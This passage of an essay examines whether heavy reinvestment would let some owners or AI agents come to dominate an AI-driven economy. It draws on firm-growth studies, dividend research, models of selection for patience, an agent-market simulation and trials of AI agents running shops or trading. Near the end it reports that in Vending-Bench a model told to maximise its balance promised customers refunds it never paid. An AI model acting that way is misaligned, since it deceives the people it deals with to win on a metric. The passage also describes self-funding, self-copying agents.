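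But political upheaval may depend on how much the economy changes, not on how much time passes. By the economist Angus Maddison's estimates, world output grew about 18-fold in the twentieth century, a little over four doublings. If one country in four wiped out its shareholders during every four doublings or so, faster growth would not improve an owner's chance of keeping her claims through a given number of doublings. That chance would be about 58% over the eight doublings of a contest against rivals who reinvest half, and about 1.5% over the 61 doublings of a contest against rivals who reinvest 90%. On this assumption, a small advantage in thrift has almost no chance of deciding who owns the economy, because the owners would have to keep their property through more than fourteen times as many doublings as the twentieth century had.

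The second assumption seems closer to the truth for an economy in which AI does most of the work. People who lost their wages would have good reason to vote for taxes on those who owned the machines, and the tax base would be large and easy to see. The heaviest reinvestors would hold most of it, so they would face losses that rise with size. But owners could move their assets to whichever country taxed them least, and a government that could raise money and fight wars without its citizens' labour might care less about how they voted. AI could also make property easier to guard. The net effect of these pressures is hard to predict, and a single decision-maker of the kind Bostrom describes could settle the matter by decree.

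If AI systems came to own property, people's property claims would depend partly on whether the AIs wanted the same courts to keep working. Robin Hanson argued in *Prefer Law To Values* (2009) that people should care more about whether future robots share their laws than whether they share their values, much as someone retiring abroad looks for a country that respects property. An AI that broke the rules to take a pensioner's shares would weaken the rules that protected its own. This protection would be strongest while people and many separate AIs held substantial wealth. It would weaken if a few AIs became much richer than everyone else, because they would need the courts less and could agree among themselves on rules that excluded others.

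## What has been measured among firms and AI agents

Even an owner whose property is safe gains on others only if reinvesting earnings leads to faster growth. Economists have decades of data on which firms grow and which fail, but most of it concerns productivity and profit and bears only indirectly on reinvestment. The evidence on AI agents consists of one detailed simulation of a market and a few trials in which a model ran a small business or traded with real money.

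### Do fitter firms grow faster?

Researchers often measure a plant's productivity by its revenue per unit of labour, materials and other inputs. Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008), in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover and Efficiency*, studied American makers of eleven products, including ready-mixed concrete, white bread and block ice, between 1977 and 1997. The census recorded quantities as well as sales for these products, so they could separate efficiency from price. A plant that makes 10% more from the same inputs and sells it 10% more cheaply has almost the same revenue as its rival, so a study of revenue alone would miss its advantage.

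Foster and colleagues found that efficient plants tend to charge less, and that efficiency and strong demand each help a plant survive. Markets therefore select for profitability, and efficiency is only one source of it, so a plant with loyal customers can outlast a more efficient one. Neither advantage depends on how much of its profit a plant reinvests, so a plant that pays out all its profit may survive as well as one that pays out none.

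Selection also works through some firms growing faster than others. To measure this, economists split an industry's productivity growth into parts, much as the Price equation does. The "within" part comes from firms becoming more productive, and the "between" part from workers or sales moving to firms that were already more productive. The rest comes from firms entering and leaving the industry.

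For example, two firms have the same number of workers, and each worker produces 120 units at one firm and 100 at the other. Over a year both firms raise output per worker by 2%, and the more productive firm's share of the workers goes from 50% to 51%. Average output per worker rises by 2.4 units, of which 2.2 come from improvement within the firms and only 0.2 from workers moving to the more productive firm.

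Real industries often look like this, or show even less selection. *Corporate performances and market selection* (Bottazzi, Dosi and colleagues, 2010) reviews several studies. In Canada after 1979, the movement of jobs between continuing plants played a negligible to moderate part in productivity growth. In Britain the contribution of movement between plants was negative, because resources moved on balance towards less productive plants. An American study found that growing and shrinking plants contributed about equally. The size and even the sign of the contribution from movement between plants can depend on the formula, but improvement within firms usually contributes more.

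*Productivity, market selection and corporate growth* (Dosi, Moschella and colleagues, 2013) made the same split for manufacturing in France, Germany, the UK and the US, and again found that change within firms dominated.

Shops are an exception. Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and C. J. Krizan reported in 2006 that nearly all productivity growth in American retailing during the 1990s came from new shops replacing less productive ones that closed. Much of this happened inside firms, as chains opened new branches and shut old ones. Selection seems to have been much stronger where firms could copy a shop that worked. This copying is a modest human version of what Patel expects of AI firms.

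Bottazzi and colleagues also tested directly whether more efficient and more profitable firms grow faster. They used data on manufacturers with at least 20 employees in Italy from 1991 to 2004 and in France from 1989 to 2004, and compared firms only within narrow industries. They measured efficiency as value added per worker, profitability as operating margin divided by sales, and growth as the yearly change in inflation-adjusted sales. More efficient firms were more profitable, and the differences in profitability persisted. But efficiency and profitability were at most weakly related to growth, in both countries and across industries.

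Alex Coad had reached a similar result in 2007 with French manufacturers. He found that profits had so little effect on later growth that one might as well treat the two as independent. If so, the second step in Friedman's argument, from profit to expansion, mostly fails among these firms.

In an earlier version of their paper, Bottazzi and colleagues attributed the weak link between profitability and growth to "large degrees of behavioural freedom". A firm with high profits can expand, but it can also pay dividends, repay debts or hold cash, and an unprofitable firm can borrow to grow. If retained earnings were the only source of funds, more profitable firms could grow at the same rate while retaining a smaller fraction of their profits. To grow by 6% a year, a firm that earns 20% on its assets would have to reinvest 30% of its profits and a firm that earns 10% would have to reinvest 60%,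 so the second firm's higher reinvestment rate would not make it grow faster than the first.

None of these studies measured reinvestment rates, so their results don't rule out selection on those rates. Profit as a share of sales also differs from return on assets, which is what matters for compounding. A direct test would apply the same split to the reinvestment rate instead of productivity. The within part would then show how much firms had changed their reinvestment policies, and the between part would show how much heavy reinvestors had gained assets.

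### Payouts and later growth

*Surprise! Higher Dividends = Higher Earnings Growth* (Robert Arnott and Clifford Asness, 2003) found that earnings in the American stock market as a whole grew faster after companies had paid out more of them. In periods since the Second World War, earnings grew by roughly 4% a year after inflation in the decade after companies had paid out an unusually large share, and hardly at all after they had paid out an unusually small share. If returns stayed the same, companies that retained more of their earnings would see faster growth instead.

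One reason could be that managers waste spare cash, as Jensen argued. Another is that managers hate to cut a dividend, so they pay a high one only when they expect earnings to hold up. In that case the dividend reflects their forecast and doesn't cause the growth.

A temporary fall in profits could also produce the pattern. Companies that normally earn 10 and pay out 5 might earn 6 in a bad year and still pay 5, which raises the payout ratio from 50% to 83%. If earnings are back at 10 a decade later, they have grown by 5.2% a year after a high payout, although the payout had no effect. Arnott and Asness allowed for such recoveries and still found that payouts predicted growth.

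Their data cover one national market over time, so they can't show whether high-payout companies outgrow low-payout ones. In 2006, Ping Zhou and William Ruland compared individual American companies and found that those with high payouts tended to have faster earnings growth afterwards. In 2008, Michael Cooper, Huseyin Gulen and Michael Schill found that companies whose assets had grown fastest later gave their shareholders markedly lower returns.

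Together these studies suggest that the return falls as firms reinvest more, at least among listed American companies. A firm that retains 60% of its earnings at a 10% return grows by 6% a year, so a rival that retains 80% grows faster only if its return is above 7.5%. The evidence on payouts suggests that for many firms the return falls too far for extra reinvestment to raise growth, and selection then favours the firm that retains less.

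### Slow selection among investors and families

Hongjun Yan concluded in 2008 that markets remove investors with wrong beliefs extremely slowly. He estimated that, with realistic numbers, an investor can hold badly mistaken beliefs for hundreds of years and still keep a substantial share of wealth.

A simple case shows why. Two investors split their money between shares and a safe asset so as to maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth. One knows the true average return on shares, and the other has it wrong by e. If σ is the volatility of shares, the mistaken investor's relative wealth shrinks at a rate of

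e²/(2σ²)

With volatility of 20% and an error of 2 percentage points, her relative wealth shrinks by 0.5% a year and halves in about 139 years. With an error of 5 points, it halves in 22 years. At a 15% return, a firm that reinvests 60% of its profits grows 1.5 percentage points a year faster than one that reinvests 50%, which is three times the rate at which the smaller error reduces her relative wealth.

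The investors in Yan's model live forever and never change their minds. This perfect persistence is the most favourable assumption for selection, yet selection is still slow. Real investors learn, die and leave their money to people with different opinions.

Selection for patience may have had more time to work across human generations. Stefanski and Trew (2020), in *Selection, Patience, and the Interest Rate*, report that the global real interest rate fell from about 12% in the fourteenth century to just over 1% today, and that the return on English land fell from about 10% in the thirteenth century to 1–2%. Economic growth rose from near zero after about 1800, which should have raised interest rates, as it does in Yan's model. Because rates fell instead, Stefanski and Trew infer that people became more patient.

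Their mechanism requires that patience varies, that parents pass it to their children, and that more patient people have larger families. Other researchers have measured the first two. Their own evidence for the third comes from a German survey that asked people to rate their patience from 0 to 10. People who called themselves patient had more children, even after allowing for age, income and other differences. In the model, children are partly a form of saving, so patient parents want more of them.

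Let β be the weight a family gives to the next generation's welfare relative to its own. Each generation, the ratio of two families' sizes is multiplied by the ratio of their βs. If one family has a β of 0.25 and the other 0.20, the first grows 25% relative to the second each 25-year generation. Over the 28 generations from 1300 to 2000, that compounds to about 500-fold.

Nobody measured patience in 1300, so Stefanski and Trew estimated it by taking the spread of patience in modern experiments and running the model backwards. By their formulas, the average β was about 0.07 in 1300 and 0.21 in 2000. In annual terms, people valued something a year away at about 90% of its present worth in 1300 and about 94% in 2000.

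They conclude that the model explains most of the fall in interest rates. But they set its rate for 2000 at 6.3%, the average return on shares, and their approximate formula gives about 11% for 1300. That is a fall of about 5 percentage points, while the historical series for the global rate fell by nearly 11. They rejected changes in risk and life expectancy as other explanations because the timing didn't fit.

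The model also assumes that children inherit their parents' patience exactly. If they inherited only half of their parents' difference from the average, each generation's gain would be about half as large. Capital in the model is a fixed amount of land, which patient families buy from impatient ones. The model therefore describes who ends up with existing assets and can't show heavy savers building new ones.

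Stefanski and Trew (2025) also modeled what happens when a few people's patience changes. When 1% of the median family line became less patient, the change soon died out. When the same number jumped to the highest level of patience, they bought up the land, other families went into debt, and a transition that would otherwise have taken thousands of years took less than a thousand. Stefanski and Trew note that the very patient people could equally be immigrants. A small group of very patient AI owners would be similar, provided the law let them buy.

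Rogers assumes a different kind of inheritance in *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection*. Like Hanson in his genetic explanation, he argues that parents discount the future by a factor of two per generation, which implies a long-run real interest rate of about 2% a year. Rogers assumes that selection finished long ago, whereas Stefanski and Trew think it will continue for thousands of years. If Rogers is right, the fall in interest rates since 1300 must have another cause.

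In Stefanski and Trew's model, families compete as if each child were a copy of its parent. This is unrealistic for people, who marry outside their family line, but it would describe copyable AI agents fairly well.

### An economy of language models

In *Economy of Minds*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) built an artificial market in which AI agents earn, pay, go bankrupt and leave descendants. All the agents in a population run on the same language model with fixed weights, but they have different prompts. One part of an agent's prompt describes when it should offer to act, and another describes how it should act. Each agent also has a fixed bid and a wealth balance.

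The agents solve tasks together, one step at a time:

1. Every agent checks whether the current situation matches its conditions for acting.
2. Among those that qualify, the agent with the highest bid wins and takes the next step.
3. The winner pays its bid to the agent that acted just before it. The first winner in a task pays the system.
4. When the task ends, the last agent to act receives the reward, if there is one.

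In a made-up example, a planner bids 2, an executor 3 and a verifier 4, and a correct answer earns 10. The planner pays 2 and receives 3 from the executor, the executor pays 3 and receives 4 from the verifier, and the verifier pays 4 and receives 10. Their gains are 1, 1 and 6. If the answer is wrong, the planner and executor still gain 1 each, but the verifier loses 4.

Over many tasks, the verifier's losses also affect the others. If only 30% of answers are right, the verifier earns 3 on average for a bid of 4 and eventually goes bankrupt, after which nobody pays the executor 4 for poor work. If 50% are right, the verifier earns 5 on average and makes a profit.

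That profit attracts competition. A new agent bids slightly above its highest rival in the first auction it qualifies for, so it is certain to act at least once, and its bid then stays fixed. In the example, new verifiers would take the work by bidding just over 4, and later entrants would outbid them until bids came close to 5. Qi and colleagues prove that the highest surviving bid approaches the value of the best available agent, provided that the same situations keep recurring, payoffs don't change over time, and good new agents keep appearing.

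Agents also pay a periodic rent, so even an agent that never wins runs out of money. The system removes agents that run out and replaces them with new ones. The language model writes each new agent's prompt as either a variant of the richest agent's prompt or a corrected version of a failed or poor agent's prompt.

Qi and colleagues tested the system on five kinds of task. Most agents could do only part of a task, because they had short answer limits, a single tool or a narrow role. The comparisons include agents that could do everything.

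| Task | Average result | Best result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (Llama-3.1-8B) | 43.9% | 57.0% | One complete agent: 51.9% |
| Financial research | 52.5% | 65.0% | One complete agent: 45.0% |
| Scientific research | 8.5% | 20.0% | Self-improving complete agents: 1.8% average, 5.0% best |
| Cost of moving data between clouds (lower is better) | 673 | 657 | An evolutionary coding agent: 930 |

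The fifth task was to arrange a neural network's calculations efficiently on a chip, scored by energy multiplied by delay (lower is better). The market averaged 39.3, and one complete agent using the same model scored 43.1.

The reported mathematics score rose from 15.9% to 57.0%, but the higher figure comes from the best run. The average run scored 8 points below the complete agent. The financial research test had only 20 questions, so each was worth 5 points, and the market's average lead over the complete agent was one or two questions.

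Qi and colleagues also tested the system with parts removed. On financial research, the average fell from 52.5% to 48.0% without auctions, to 33.5% without variants of rich agents, and to 26.0% without corrected versions of failed ones. Rewriting prompts contributed far more than the auctions. In the scientific run, descendants of a single executor agent handled nine of the eleven successful tasks, and their prompt grew from four general instructions to eight specific checks, such as comparing the number of equations with the number of unknowns.

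This is cumulative selection, and it supports the idea that markets can build complex skills when agents are easy to copy. But a language model writes each new prompt using the parent's record, so the variation isn't blind.

In the financial task, Qi and colleagues also tested whether one capable agent would take over. They added a generalist that could use all four tools. Its line briefly expanded and then shrank back to a single agent, while the specialists' lines grew to between five and eight agents each. They attribute this to the generalist's prompt, which accumulated broad cautions while the specialists' prompts became more focused. But every agent used the same model, so none could gain an advantage by buying a better one, as a rich firm could.

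Much of what makes this economy work would be missing from an open market. A benchmark with known correct answers supplies the reward. The designers limit the number of agents, set the rent and choose which agents have descendants. They also give every new agent its starting money, and the rules don't charge its parent for it. If an agent goes bankrupt during a task, the system deletes it, restores the others' wealth to its level before the attempt, and runs the task again. Real firms don't get their losses back when a business partner fails. In Boudry and Friederich's terms, this is breeding, with money as the selection criterion.

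The agents also can't change their bids. Qi and colleagues tried letting the language model choose bids and making bids proportional to wealth, but fixed bids worked best. They note that Eric Baum, who built a similar market of simple programs in the 1990s, found that adjustable bids could cause speculative bubbles. In an open market, nobody could forbid agents to adjust their prices or easily stop them from colluding. Payments among cartel members cancel out, so bankruptcy removes a cartel only if it loses money to outsiders. Qi and colleagues accept that a profitable cartel could persist or become a monopoly.

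The most important omission for reinvestment is that the agents can't spend their wealth, invest it or pay it to an owner. Bids don't depend on wealth, so a rich agent has no more influence over the next task than a poor one with the same bid. Wealth keeps an agent alive and makes it more likely to have descendants. The experiment therefore shows selection for useful work but can't show whether agents that reinvest more would come to own more. Testing that would require agents that can buy something productive, such as more computing time, and that spend different shares of their income on it.

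### AI systems that run a business

In Project Vend, a trial in early 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in business, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, while people did the physical work. The shop started with about $1,000 and ended with less than $800. The model sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them and let customers talk it into discounts.

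Anthropic reported in December 2025 that newer models and better tools for tracking costs had nearly eliminated loss-making weeks. The project had also expanded to New York and London, but people made that decision. A second AI, acting as chief executive, was supposed to impose discipline but approved most requests for lenient treatment. When *The Wall Street Journal* hosted a version of the shop in its newsroom, reporters persuaded the AI to give stock away, and the shop lost more than $1,000.

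Andon Labs also runs Vending-Bench, a simulation in which a model starts with $500 and operates a vending machine for a year. In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,000 on average, compared with about $5,500 for Gemini 3 Pro, the previous leader. Andon Labs had told Claude to do whatever it took to maximise its final balance, and Claude promised customers refunds that it never paid. This fits Hendrycks's expectation that systems with weaker constraints will do better, although the customers were simulated.

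An increase from $500 to $8,000 in a year is closer to a steady income of about $20 a day than to compound growth of four doublings. The vending machine holds a limited amount of stock and the model can't buy a second machine, so once the first is full, extra money sits in the account. The model pays nothing out, yet its reinvestment rate is low, because idle cash is not a productive asset.

Trading gives an agent more room to compound its gains. In October 2025 the company Nof1 gave six language models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency derivatives for about two and a half weeks. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max gained about 22% and a DeepSeek model about 5%, while the other four lost between 30% and 63%. Qwen's share of the combined money rose from 17% to about 28%. No model could withdraw money, so the entire shift came from differences in returns. A single short contest with borrowed money can't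 separate skill from luck.

Some AI agents have become rich without earning much. In 2024, the investor Marc Andreessen sent $50,000 in bitcoin to Andy Ayrey's chatbot Truth Terminal. Enthusiasts then sent it a cryptocurrency it had promoted, and its holdings were soon worth millions on paper. Ayrey looks after the wallet, so a person still controls the money.

Automaton, an open-source project that Sigil Wen released in February 2026, has agents closer to those in the selection argument. Each agent pays for its own computing from a cryptocurrency wallet, switches to cheaper models when money runs low, and stops when it runs out. A successful agent can create a copy of itself and fund it from its own wallet, so the parent pays for reproduction, unlike in Economy of Minds. The design has the components that selection on reinvestment needs, but it doesn't show that such agents can earn more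 than they cost to run.

Running costs set a minimum size for growth. If an agent earns 20% a month on its assets and needs $150 a month for computing, it has to hold more than $750 to grow. With $1,000, it has $50 left to reinvest and grows by 5% in the first month. With $700, it loses $10 in the first month and more each month after that, even though it reinvests everything it can. The threshold falls as computing gets cheaper or the agent earns a higher return. An agent below the threshold needs an outside backer, who then decides how much it can invest.
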